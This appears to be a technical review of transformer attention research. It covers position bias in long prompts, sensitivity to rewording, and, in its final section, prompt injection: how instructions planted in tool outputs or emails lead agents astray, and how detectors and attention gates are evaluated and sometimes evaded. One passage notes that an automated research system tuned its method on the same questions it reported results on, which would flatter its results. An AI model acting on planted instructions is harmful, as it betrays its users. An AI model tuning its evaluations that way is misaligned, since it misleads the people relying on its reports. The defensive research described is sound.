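With four layers, the exponent is 3 and the divisor is 6. At x = 0.01, the logarithm is about 4.6 and its cube about 98, so the influence is about 16. It falls to 0.055 at the midpoint and 0.0002 at x = 0.9. The first tenth of the prompt has 80 per cent of the influence, and the second half has less than 1 per cent. An attention plot of this model would not show this imbalance, because each query spreads its weight evenly.

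### Residual connections and position encoding

With attention alone, the end of the prompt would be the worst place for anything important. Residual connections counteract this because each layer adds its output to the state already at each position. Lee describes this as letting a token keep its identity for longer while information mixes. In Chowdhury's simplified model, each layer combines a share 1 − α of the existing state with a share α from attention.

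It helps to trace influence backwards from the last token. At each layer, the trace stays where it is with probability 1 − α, or jumps with probability α to a random position no later than the current one. It can never move forwards. A trace that makes r jumps behaves like a model with r attention layers, so the new formula is an average of the old ones:

ρ(x) = Σᵣ C(H, r) αʳ (1 − α)^(H−r) (ln(1/x))^(r−1) / (r−1)!

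The sum runs from r = 1 to H, and C(H, r) counts the ways to choose the r layers where jumps occur. Traces with no jumps stay on the last token, which adds (1 − α)^H to that token's share.

For four layers and α = 0.5, the influence is 5.6 at x = 0.01, 0.57 at the midpoint and 0.29 at x = 0.9. The last token gets an extra sixteenth of the total influence, which in a prompt of 1,000 tokens is more than 60 times the average token's share.

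The shape Chowdhury calls a U is lowest just before the last token, so its right arm is one token wide. That arm can't explain why models used the last passage well, because the question follows the passages in Liu and colleagues' prompts and the last token is never part of a passage.

Position encoding can widen the right arm of the curve. ALiBi, one such method, subtracts from each attention score an amount proportional to the distance between the tokens. With a penalty of 0.01 per token, an equally good match 100 positions further back gets 37 per cent as much weight, and one 500 positions further back gets less than 1 per cent. Most jumps are then short. Traces with few jumps stay near the end, while those with many collect at the start because they can go no further back, leaving fewer in the middle than at either end.

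Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, prove under mild assumptions that the causal mask shifts influence towards the beginning with every layer, whereas stronger residual connections and an encoding that favours nearby tokens shift it towards the end. They do not claim that every combination of these effects gives a U shape. Huan and Yuan (2026), in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, show that neither the mask nor the residual connections alone force one. Chowdhury's description of the U shape as a "structural inevitability" is therefore too strong.

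### Comparing the theory with real models

Chowdhury tested the formula on an untrained 24-layer model, Qwen2-0.5B, using prompts of 2,048 tokens. The ranking of positions by influence had a correlation of 0.99 with the predicted ranking. Removing the rotary position encoding made almost no difference, as expected, because rotating random queries and keys leaves them just as random. The encoding therefore cannot favour nearby tokens until training has shaped the queries and keys.

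Herasimchyk and colleagues studied trained models with attention rollout, a method that multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate each input token's influence on the last position. Suppose the last token attends to token B with weight 0.3, and B attended to token A with weight 0.5 in the layer before. This route contributes 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 to A's influence, and rollout adds up all such routes.

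Earlier versions of rollout either ignored residual connections or assumed that attention always supplies half of the new state. Herasimchyk and colleagues instead estimate attention's share λ at each layer from the sizes of the vectors:

λ = (|state after| + |attention output| − |state before|) / (2 · |state after|)

If the state has size 10 before the layer and 11 after it, and the attention output has size 2, then λ is 3/22, or about 14 per cent. Over 32 layers with that share, a trace would make four or five jumps on average. It would make 16 if the share were always a half, and 32 without residual connections. With that many jumps, nearly all the influence ends up at the start.

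Rollout also needs attention weights. For models with ALiBi, Herasimchyk and colleagues got them by setting every content-based score to zero, which leaves only the mask and the distance penalty. Rotary encoding acts on the queries and keys themselves, so removing the content would also remove the position signal. For those models, they averaged attention over many texts and adjusted it for how much each position passes on, which may be very little for an attention sink.

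They compared the predictions with measured influence in ten models on three collections of text. They measured each input token's influence by calculating how strongly a small change in its vector would affect the probability of the predicted next token, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts of 256 tokens. They also checked the comparison by blanking out tokens. They scored each prediction by the average distance its influence would have to move to match the measured profile, as a fraction of the prompt's length.

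| Share assigned to attention | Mean error |
|---|---|
| All of it (no residual connections) | 0.62 |
| Half at every layer | 0.60 |
| Measured separately for each layer | 0.09 |

For a text of 256 tokens, an error of 0.62 means the influence is misplaced by about 158 positions on average, and 0.09 means about 23. The new method reduced the error by about 85 per cent against both baselines. The baselines were weak, since the version without residual connections puts almost all the influence on the first token, which real models do not do. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers strengthened or weakened the attention output in six models. Rollout correctly predicted whether influence would shift towards the beginning or the end in all 24 comparisons.

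### What training changes

Chowdhury objects that Herasimchyk and colleagues take the residual shares from trained models and so cannot cleanly separate the effects of architecture from those of training. The criticism is fair, and it applies even more to the models with rotary encoding, where the attention averages also come from trained weights. The result from the untrained Qwen2 model avoids this problem and shows that some position bias exists before training.

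In Qwen2-0.5B, training raised the ratio between the influence of the most and least influential positions in the prompt from about 100 to about 1,000. Chowdhury suggests that the model learns little about using the middle because the training signal that reaches those positions is also weak. Training also spread the spike in influence on the last token over the final 10 to 15 per cent of the prompt, and added peaks where one document ended and another began. So in this model, the early advantage comes from the architecture, but the model learns much of the useful advantage at the end during training.

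None of these measurements shows how often a model will give the wrong answer. Chowdhury says that influence is not a measure of retrieval accuracy, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to future work. Li and colleagues' results suggest that the connection is weak. The English gap for Qwen3-235B was a third of the gap for Qwen3-1.7B, although both models use a causal mask and residual connections, and larger models usually have more layers in which the bias can build up. The uniform attention in the derivation also disappears with training. A trained head can put nearly all its weight on one token in the middle and carry that token's information to the end in a single step.

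Nor can a bias that depends only on position explain why a model fails on one prompt and succeeds on another of the same length. In the middle of 64,000 tokens, MiMo-v2-Flash lost 88 points when the surrounding text consisted of solved maths problems, but gained 2 points when it was unrelated news and encyclopedia text. The position was the same in both cases. (Qwen 2.5-7B did lose about 30 points even among unrelated text, so for some models position matters more on its own.)

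Position and content could combine through the softmax, which turns attention scores into weights. Suppose the right token has a score of 8, 100 unrelated tokens have a score of 0, and being in the middle lowers a token's score by 2. Moving the right token from the end to the middle reduces its weight from 0.97 to 0.80, which may do no harm. Now add a similar-looking token near the end with a score of 7. The same move reduces the right token's weight from 0.71 to 0.25, and most of the attention goes to the wrong token. The position penalty is the same in both cases, but it changes which token gets the most attention only when another token has a similar score. To explain the error, we would have to find out why the wrong token scored 7.

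### Attempts to correct the bias

If position adds a fixed amount to attention, it should be possible to measure and subtract it. Hsieh and colleagues tried this in 2024. *Information Representation Fairness in Long-Document Embeddings* (2026) describes how their method moves a dummy passage through the prompt and records how much attention it receives at each position, which gives a baseline for position alone. Chowdhury reports that subtracting this baseline significantly improved the use of text in the middle.

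Tang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting*, tested a related correction on an older technique called attention sorting. In attention sorting, the model reads a set of documents and generates the first token of its answer, and the software adds up the attention each document receives from that token. It then moves the documents with the most attention to the end, where many models use them best, and repeats the process up to five times. Tang and colleagues suspected that the repetitions were necessary only because position distorts the first measurement. They assumed that the documents that received little attention were irrelevant, used them to estimate the distortion, and corrected for it before sorting once.

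They used prompts of about 28,000 tokens and 600 questions for each of two models based on Llama 2.

| Method | LLaMA-2-7B-32K-Instruct | YaRN-Llama-2-7b-64k |
|---|---|---|
| No sorting | 72.8% | 35.8% |
| One sort | 94.8% | 47.2% |
| One sort with correction | 94.8% | 55.8% |
| Five sorts | 95.5% | 70.7% |

The correction had almost no room to improve the first model's results, because a single sort already put the right document very close to the end. In the second model, which is strongly biased towards recent text, the correction closed only 37 per cent of the gap between sorting once and sorting five times.

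The experiment doesn't quite support Tang and colleagues' conclusion that repeated sorting has benefits beyond correcting position bias. Each round moves the right document closer to the end, where the model can respond to it more strongly, so repetition may simply be a better way of overcoming the same bias. Reordering also changes which documents can attend to which, and therefore changes the queries and keys, an effect that no adjustment to the first set of weights can reproduce. The experiment did not test either possibility. An automated research system ran it and wrote most of the paper. The system chose the correction's settings using the same questions it reported results on, which would tend to make the correction look better, so the failure to match five sorts is probably real, at least for this model.

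Repeating the important part of a long prompt at the end works better than cutting out the middle. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that text can be hard for a model to use and still contain the answer. When Zhang and colleagues put a second copy of the problem at the end of 8,000-token prompts, all nine models came within 4 points of their normal accuracy. At 64,000 tokens, two of the four models they tested this way still fell 10 to 12 points short.

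Reasoning before answering may help in a similar way, because the model can restate a fact from the middle of the prompt close to where it will need it. Li and colleagues examined 65 questions on which DeepSeek-V3.2 did better with reasoning than without. In 38 per cent of these, the version without reasoning had failed to reconcile passages that contradicted each other, and in another 28 per cent it had not picked out the most relevant passage. At least part of the improvement therefore came from comparing what the passages said.

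## The same request in different words: why the answer changes

Prompt sensitivity is a change in a model's output caused by rewording or reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning. In 2023, Sclar and colleagues measured it by varying only formatting, such as separators, capitalization, and spacing. They found accuracy gaps of up to 76 percentage points between formats with the same meaning, according to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026). Newer models are still sensitive to wording, although part of the measured effect comes from how researchers score the answers.

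### How often rewording changes the result

In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested more than 20 models on six benchmarks. They had a language model rewrite each question in several ways. For example, "What is the capital of France?" might become "Which city is France's capital?" They kept only the versions that other models judged equivalent, and human annotators agreed with these judgements on 97 to 98 per cent of the pairs they checked. The median question had between seven and ten versions, depending on the benchmark.

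The researchers then counted the questions that a model answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others. For the median model, these made up 55 per cent of TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 37 per cent of MMLU. The figure was 20 to 24 per cent on two maths tests and a test of tool use. It was only 6 per cent on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, because the models failed most of those in every wording.

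Models can also give different answers to the same prompt, because software usually picks each token partly at random. When Qwen3-8B was tested on TruthfulQA, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6 per cent of the time, compared with 17.2 per cent for two answers to different wordings. Faghih and colleagues compared 12 combinations of model and test, and found that rewording had a larger effect than repetition in 11 of them. The exception was a model that got only about 1 per cent of the questions right.

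Reasoning before answering doesn't reliably stop a model's answers from changing with the wording. When Faghih and colleagues turned on reasoning in six Qwen3 models, average accuracy on MMLU fell by 3 points, while the share of questions the models got right in every wording fell by 10.9 points. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, however, reasoning increased that share in all six models.

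### What scoring contributes

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity comes from rigid scoring. Many multiple-choice tests are scored by comparing the probabilities the model gives to fixed answer strings, so a model that would have expressed the right choice differently can be marked wrong. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under this method ranged from 25 to 90 per cent across 12 prompt templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When another language model compared the written answers with the correct ones, the standard deviation was about half a percentage point.

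*Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) also suggests that scoring matters. Scoring each answer option by its most probable paraphrase typically narrowed the gap between a model's results in different languages. But language models used as judges are also somewhat sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under two equivalent judging prompts on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini did so on seven. Ten questions is a tiny sample, and choosing between two responses is harder than checking one against a known answer.

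Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models, but their own human check does not fully support this. People marked the answers to 50 questions from each of six datasets under all 12 templates. For 27 per cent of the questions, the answer was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the figure was 48 per cent.

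Average accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change. If a new wording makes five of a model's correct answers wrong and five of its wrong answers correct, its score is unchanged even though ten answers are different. Sadrieh found that the interaction between the phrasing and the question accounted for 54 per cent of the variability on individual examples, and that a single template was rarely best or worst for all of them. So there is a real effect to explain inside the model, and it depends on the question as well as the wording.

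### Heads whose output names the task

*Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of asking for the same thing. An instruction prompt describes the task, as in "The capital city of Japan is", while an example prompt gives solved examples before the question, as in "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The study covers 13 models and 17 simple tasks, such as naming capitals, antonyms and plurals. On one set of antonym questions, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy varied fourfold depending on the prompt.

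The researchers looked for attention heads that represent the task itself. At the end of its computation, a model multiplies the residual stream by an output matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. Applying the same matrix to a single head's output, a technique known as the logit lens, gives a ranked list of tokens. For prompts about capitals, head 25 in layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave "cities" and its variants in both prompting styles. For prompts about which company makes a product, it gave "companies".

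Yang and colleagues call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten tokens is on a list of words that describe the task. It qualifies for a prompting style if it does so on at least 10 per cent of that style's prompts. The criteria are lenient and the choice of words is subjective, though lists written by several language models yielded comparable heads.

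On prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73 per cent of a task's lexical task heads were the same in both styles. To test whether these heads also had the same function in both, Yang and colleagues recorded their average output over many prompts of one style, scaled it up and inserted it into a bare prompt such as "Japan:", which doesn't specify a task. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one answer. Outputs from instruction prompts and from example prompts raised accuracy by similar amounts. Outputs from a related task, naming a country's currency, did not have the same effect.

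This restored between 10 and 90 per cent of task performance, depending on the task. So for some tasks, most of the relevant information must be elsewhere. Earlier researchers had found another kind of task representation, the function vector. Instruction prompts and example prompts both produce function vectors, but mostly through different attention heads. The logit lens would also miss any representation that doesn't translate into words.

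### Weak signals and competing tasks

Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the shared heads, and the heads' outputs were larger. Both quantities also rose as the researchers added examples to a prompt. In 14 of the 17 tasks, accuracy rose with the number of active heads or with the size of their output.

Extra examples might improve accuracy in some other way and strengthen the lexical task heads as a side effect. Yang and colleagues therefore took prompts that had failed and replaced these heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from prompts that had succeeded. This repaired some of the failures. It also caused more of the retrieval heads, whose outputs decode to possible answers such as "Tokyo", to promote the right answer, and to promote it more strongly. The lexical task heads seem to indicate what kind of fact is wanted, and the retrieval heads supply the fact.

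The strength of the signal matters because a prompt can fit more than one task. In "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the intended task is to name the producer, which for the Bluesmobile, a car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, is Dodge. But North Korea is both the producer of the Hwasong-6 missile and the country it comes from, and the model's output was "America". Ambiguous prompts activated the heads for naming a producer less, and those for naming a country more, than prompts with clear examples such as "Gmail: Google". A separate test with lists of numbers gave similar results.

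Yang and colleagues describe this part of the work as exploratory. The ambiguous example also gives the prompt a second reasonable meaning, so the request is not quite the same one in different words. Still, the work suggests how a harmless-looking change could alter an answer without making the model less capable of the task.

The study's explanation goes back only as far as the heads' outputs. A weak output could mean that the head attended elsewhere or that there was less for it to copy. The study does not trace which words in the prompt raised or lowered the heads' attention scores. Methods such as QK attribution, which splits a score into contributions from pairs of features, could help answer that question.

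### Recalled facts and copied text

A statement in the prompt may also contradict a fact the model learned in training. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (Campregher, Chen and colleagues, 2025) repeated and extended earlier experiments on this conflict. A typical prompt began with "Redefine:" and the statement that the official language of Australia is Indonesian, then started the same sentence again for the model to finish. GPT-2 could answer all 10,000 questions correctly without the false statement, but gave the true answer only 412 times with it.

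Two heads, head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11, favour the true answer. Campregher and colleagues multiplied these heads' attention to the false word. The heads reduce the probability of a word they attend to, so more attention to "Indonesian" makes the model less likely to repeat it. Scaling the attention of randomly chosen heads in the same layers by up to ten times mostly did not stop GPT-2 from repeating the falsehood.

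The researchers then replaced "Redefine" with nine alternatives, including "Repeat", "New fact" and "Pretend the following is true". Each important head still favoured the same answer, though the strength varied somewhat. Changing the sentence structure affected the answers much more. Besides the plain form, the researchers used two forms that name the subject first, beginning "Consider" or "Many people know". The table gives the number of true answers out of 10,000 for five of the nine combinations, with the two heads' attention to the false word unchanged, multiplied by 5 and multiplied by 10.

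| False statement | Sentence to complete | Unchanged | × 5 | × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Plain | 412 | 5,032 | 5,274 |
| Plain | Consider | 603 | 6,175 | 3,924 |
| Consider | Plain | 2,186 | 7,651 | 5,427 |
| Consider | Consider | 45 | 2,896 | 4,481 |
| Many people know | Many people know | 10 | 2,990 | 3,297 |

Changing only the sentence structure, and not the heads, raised the number of true answers from 10 to 2,186. Campregher and colleagues suggest that a second sentence with the same structure as the first is a clearer cue to copy. That would fit the behaviour of induction heads, but the experiment did not test this explanation directly.

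The two heads appear to suppress copying in general, whether or not the copied word is true. Earlier work had suggested that they specifically suppress false statements. To test this, the researchers put the true answer in the prompt, so that copying and recall would agree. If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have done little harm. But GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90 per cent when the researchers multiplied the attention by 5, and below 70 per cent when they multiplied it by 10.

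Suppressing a copy doesn't guarantee that the model will recall the fact, either. In 62 per cent of GPT-2's prompts, the subject's name already contained the true answer. When the researchers multiplied the attention by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 per cent of these prompts, but to only 23 per cent of the others. So these heads can change which of two answers the model gives. But because the researchers set the attention by hand, the experiment can't show how a word like "Consider" changes the scores in normal use.

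### The distance between two prompts inside the model

Rewording can also be studied without singling out any heads. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, start with the hidden states that two equivalent prompts produce at the same layer, meaning the vectors in the residual stream. Let h₀ and h₁ be the two states, and let g be the gradient, which gives the response of the next token's log probability to a small change in h₀. If the states are close together, then

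change in log probability ≈ g · (h₁ − h₀)

A dot product can't be larger than the product of the two vectors' lengths, which gives an upper limit:

|change in log probability| ≤ |g| × |h₁ − h₀|

For example, if the gradient has length 0.1 and the states are 5 apart, the log probability can change by at most 0.5, so the token's probability can rise or fall by a factor of up to 1.65. If the states were identical, rewording would not change the probability.

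In Llama3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from nearly 0 in the first layers to about 70 in the last. The gradient shrank over the same layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising overall. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, which brought pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They argue that language models are sensitive to wording because these models push equivalent prompts apart instead of grouping them.

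The distances are not directly comparable because Liu and Chu rescaled the image vectors to length 1 before measuring. No two could then be more than 2 apart, so a distance of 70 is only possible without rescaling. Every layer adds to the residual stream, so some of the growth may reflect longer vectors. The linear approximation also assumes that the states are close, which is doubtful at a distance of 70, and Liu and Chu acknowledge that it may introduce errors. A high limit allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one. If the difference between the states is perpendicular to the gradient, the approximation predicts no change.

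Some evidence suggests that the distance matters. Within each family, models with a higher average limit tended to score higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. When Liu and Chu forced the two states to be the same at one layer, sensitivity fell, though we would expect removing the difference to help.

The method is more useful for comparing how far different edits move the state. Reordering the template's tokens moved it more than replacing a token with a synonym. On a set of open-ended instructions, typing errors had the largest effect, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute the effect of typing errors to the way they break familiar words into different tokens. But a single distance combines the effects of attention and the feed-forward layers, so we can't use it to tell which attention scores changed or which words changed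 them.

### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, split a model's output score into contributions from combinations of input words. In "He is a green hand", the words "green" and "hand" together mean "beginner", which neither means alone. An interaction is the part of the score that appears only when all the words in a combination are present. To measure it, the researchers mask words and run the model again. For two words,

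I = v(both) − v(green only) − v(hand only) + v(neither)

where v is the score for the correct next token. Suppose the score is 3 with both words, 0.5 with only "green", 0.2 with only "hand" and 0 with neither. The interaction is then 3 − 0.5 − 0.2 + 0 = 2.3, so most of the score depends on having the two words together.

In one example, the model was asked which of four animals does not lay eggs. The correct answer was B, dogs, but changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model choose A, chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" fell only from 0.62 to 0.61, while the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06. The model still connected laying with eggs, but the combination that linked the negation to dogs no longer supported the right answer.

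Qin and colleagues compared the strongest interactions across templates that differed only in details such as capitals and separators. They counted an interaction as stable if it kept its sign and its strength stayed between half and double the original. When the answer changed, about half of the interactions reversed their sign, and at most 7 per cent were stable. Even when the answer stayed the same, most were unstable. A test of accuracy would therefore not reveal that the interactions behind a model's answer can change considerably while the answer stays the same.

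They also ranked 50 open models by the average relative change in their interactions. Scores ranged from 1.27 to 1.75, on a scale where a doubling counts as 0.67 and any reversal of sign counts as 2, the maximum. Interactions were more stable in larger models, in models trained to follow instructions, and in models that use all their parameters for every token. Adding examples to the prompt also increased stability, and in most models the first example had the largest effect. The benefit of size is less clear in the models' answers. Sadrieh cites a study of Llama-2-chat in which the spread across prompts was slightly larger for the 70-billion-parameter model than for the 7-billion-parameter one.

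All four factors mainly stabilised interactions among a few words, while those among many words remained unstable. Part of that difference may come from the arithmetic, because the formula for ten words adds and subtracts 1,024 scores, and small shifts in each can add up to a large change. The decomposition reproduces the model's scores exactly by construction, so this match does not prove that the model computes its answer from these combinations.

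The method also cannot trace the change back to the word that caused it. Even the short question about eggs has 13 words, including its options, which gives 8,192 masked versions. Qin and colleagues treat the template as fixed background, so "ANSWERS" is not part of any interaction they measure. They can identify which combinations of words in the question changed after the edit, but not the attention scores through which the edited word affected them.

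## An instruction planted in a document: when attention leaves the user's request

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants an instruction in text that a language model will read, such as a web page, an email or the output of another program, hoping that the model will follow it instead of the user's request. The risk is greatest with agents, models that can act through other software, because a planted instruction might make an agent send private files to a stranger. When such attacks succeed, the attention of certain heads tends to shift from the user's request to the planted text. Researchers have used this shift to detect attacks and have recently begun to control attention to prevent them.

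### One sequence for instructions and data

Suppose a user asks for a summary of a web page. The software joins the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and the page into one sequence of tokens, and adds role tags that mark whether each part came from the developer, the user or a tool. But the tags are also tokens, and each attention head applies the same query, key and value matrices at every position, whoever wrote the text there. Gupta and Tembey (2026) conclude in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* that models have no hard architectural boundary between instructions and data.

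The causal mask is a hard boundary, but a similar mask between the request and the web page would make the task impossible, because the model has to read the page to summarise it. Models must instead learn from training which text to obey and which to treat as information.

Ignoring every instruction outside the user's request would not work either, because some of them serve the user's purpose. *AlignSentinel* (Jia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a writing assistant that calls a grammar checker, which may return an instruction such as "use active voice for clarity".

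### Measuring attention to the request

Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Tracker*, measured how much attention the last token of a prompt pays to the original instruction, because the model's state at that token determines the first word of its answer. For each head, they calculated

A = Σᵢ aᵢ

where aᵢ is the attention weight on token i and the sum runs over the tokens of the instruction. In Llama3-8B, this total was high for some heads on ordinary prompts and much lower when the data contained a planted instruction. Hung and colleagues call this the distraction effect. It was stronger for the types of attack that succeeded more often.

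Most heads do not show the effect clearly, so the method first selects those that do. Hung and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 random sentences and ran each one through the model with and without a simple planted instruction. They kept a head if

μ_normal − kσ_normal > μ_attack + kσ_attack

where μ is the mean of A, σ is its standard deviation and k sets how strict the rule is. For example, take a head with a mean of 0.6 on normal prompts and 0.2 on attacked ones. If both standard deviations are 0.04 and k is 4, the rule compares 0.44 with 0.36, and the head qualifies. If the standard deviations are 0.06, it compares 0.36 with 0.44, and the head does not.

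With k = 4, about 0.3 per cent of Llama3-8B's heads qualified, or roughly three out of 1,024. The focus score is the average of A over the selected heads, and the detector flags a prompt if this score falls below a threshold.

Hung and colleagues evaluated the detector by its AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen attack as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For Llama3-8B on deepset, a public collection of short prompts, the AUROC was 0.986 with the selected heads and 0.821 with all heads. Across five models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, it was between 0.97 and 0.99 on deepset and at least 0.99 on a second collection. Prompt-Guard, a separate model trained to detect attacks, scored 0.75 on deepset and 0.97 on the second collection.

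Hung and colleagues compared three datasets using the Qwen2 model and found that the same heads showed the largest differences in all three. They concluded that heads selected once on artificial sentences would work on other data too. They also found that longer documents lowered the focus score only slightly.

### The re-test with agents

Kawasaki and Lee (2026) tested these claims in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* using AgentDojo, which simulates agents working through multi-step tasks. Its planted instructions sit inside long, structured tool outputs, such as bank records. They used the same five models and corrected an error in the original code that had misplaced the boundary between instruction and data for some models. They also tested the claims on two other collections in which a model handles tool outputs or emails.

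The table gives the average AUROC over the five models. AttnDA is Kawasaki and Lee's own classifier. "Artificial" means a method learned from sentences like those Hung and colleagues used, and "same source" means it learned from other examples in the collection it was tested on.

| Test collection | Attention Tracker, artificial | Attention Tracker, same source | AttnDA, artificial | AttnDA, same source |
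|---|---|---|---|---|
| deepset | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| LLMail-Inject | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| InjecAgent | 0.72 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| AgentDojo | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.94 |

Attention Tracker did as well as before on short prompts, but its AUROC on AgentDojo was barely better than chance. AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem. In Llama3-8B, the focus scores of harmless and attacked AgentDojo prompts largely overlapped. Selecting new attention heads from AgentDojo examples hardly helped.

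AttnDA uses the same kind of measurement but includes every head. It multiplies each head's focus on the request by a weight and adds up the results. Apart from a small stabilising term, the weight is

w = (μ_attack − μ_normal) / (σ²_attack + σ²_normal)

A head gets a large weight if its focus on the request differs clearly between attacked and harmless prompts. The weight is positive if that focus rises during an attack and negative if it falls. Attention Tracker uses only heads whose focus falls. When Kawasaki and Lee trained AttnDA on AgentDojo with Qwen2-1.5B, 42 per cent of the heads had positive weights. These heads accounted for 27 per cent of the total squared weight, compared with less than 4 per cent in the other collections.

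So the attention weights did contain a usable signal in agent tasks, but it differed from the signal in the other collections. Classifiers trained on those collections scored only 0.62 to 0.65 on AgentDojo. The exact share of heads that moved the other way is uncertain, because the AgentDojo result rests on just 51 examples and about a quarter of the heads did not reliably keep the same sign when Kawasaki and Lee resampled the training data.

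Attention still transferred better than the residual stream. A classifier trained on the final layer's activations averaged 0.58 on datasets it hadn't seen in training, while Attention Tracker averaged 0.75 and AttnDA 0.79.

Jia and colleagues also object to averaging a few heads and applying a fixed threshold. Their classifier uses the attention from every token of the incoming text to every token of the request, across all heads. It learns to distinguish between text with instructions that conflict with the request, text with instructions that support it, and text with no instructions. It worked better when it processed each pair of tokens before averaging, which suggests some of the useful information is in individual pairs.

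### Planted instructions that work and those that fail

A planted instruction doesn't always change the model's answer, so Gupta and Tembey separated the attacks that did from those that didn't and compared each group with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two models. Besides Attention Tracker, they tested PIShield, a classifier trained to detect planted instructions from the residual stream at the last token. The table shows the AUROC for each group.

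| Model and detector | Successful attacks | Failed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B, Attention Tracker | 0.949 | 0.691 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, PIShield | 0.637 | 0.898 |
| Gemma-4-26B, Attention Tracker | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Gemma-4-26B, PIShield | 0.821 | 0.980 |

Attention Tracker was much better at detecting attacks that worked, and PIShield was better at detecting those that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant planted instruction is easy for a model to recognise and reject, so it produces a strong sign of its presence but has little influence on the answer. Attention at the last token may be a better measure of influence, because it reflects which text the model draws on as it begins to answer.

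The two groups of attacks may also differ in wording or length, which could account for part of the gap. To get enough successful attacks, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed ones with strengthened versions, 53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma. They leave matched attacks and causal interventions to future work.

### Mistaking the source of a text

A model might follow a planted instruction because it represents the text as coming from the user. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) calls this role confusion and argues that models infer who wrote a text mainly from how it sounds, even when the role tag indicates a different source.

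To measure this, Ye and colleagues trained role probes, simple classifiers that estimate a token's role from its residual stream. In ordinary conversations, role tags and writing style go together, so a probe could learn either one. They therefore placed identical passages of web text inside different role tags. Only the tag differed consistently, so the probes had to learn its effect on the model's activations. The probability that a probe assigns to the user role is the token's "Userness".

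They then took 200 real conversations and retagged the users' messages as tool output. If the tags determined the role, Userness should have fallen to nearly zero. In four models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, it stayed between 76 and 88 per cent. The text sounded like a user, and the probes classified it that way despite the tag.

Userness also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 trials with an agent, Ye and colleagues kept the planted command the same and varied the text around it. They measured Userness on the command alone, before the model generated anything. The attack succeeded in 2 per cent of the trials with the lowest Userness and 70 per cent of those with the highest.

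This is good evidence that the apparent role of a text is related to whether a model obeys it, but weaker evidence for Ye and colleagues' claim that role confusion is the whole mechanism. The surrounding text could have raised Userness and obedience separately. Ruling this out would require changing the role direction inside the model while keeping the prompt the same.

### Does the shift cause the behaviour?

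The detection results show only a correlation, so they can't settle whether a model follows a planted instruction because its attention moved or whether something earlier in the computation causes both. The same problem arose in the older dispute over attention as explanation. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026) test this more directly in *Heads of Security*, because their defence changes only the attention scores.

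The surrounding software first labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template. Trusted tokens include the user's request and the model's own answer, while untrusted tokens usually come from tools. Each head then learns a gate for every combination of a query label and a key label, which changes the attention score to

s′ᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + log σ(g)

In this formula, g is the learned number for that combination, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. Adding log σ(g) to the score multiplies the position's unnormalized weight by σ(g), and softmax then rescales the weights to sum to 1. For example, if a head attends equally to the request and a planted instruction, and σ(g) is 1 for the request and 0.1 for the instruction, their weights change from 0.5 each to about 0.91 and 0.09.

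For Llama-3.3-70B, the defence trains 46,080 numbers and leaves the model's 70 billion parameters unchanged. Training adjusts those numbers to make answers that follow the user's request more likely than answers that follow the planted instruction.

Shilov and colleagues tested the gates against attackers that had learned from their earlier failures. With the gates, the highest success rate among these attackers fell from 99 to 1 per cent on Llama and from 97 to 10 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. SecAlign, a defence that fine-tunes the model, reduced the rate only to 82 per cent on Llama and 85 per cent on GPT-OSS-20B.

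Even with the gates, an attacker with full access to GPT-OSS-20B reached a 50 per cent success rate, though this took about three times as much computing power as without them. The gates can also make a model less useful. On AgentDyn, where outside material can contain helpful instructions, the Llama model's completion rate fell from 34 to 18 per cent with the gates, although on AgentDojo without attacks it completed slightly more tasks with them.

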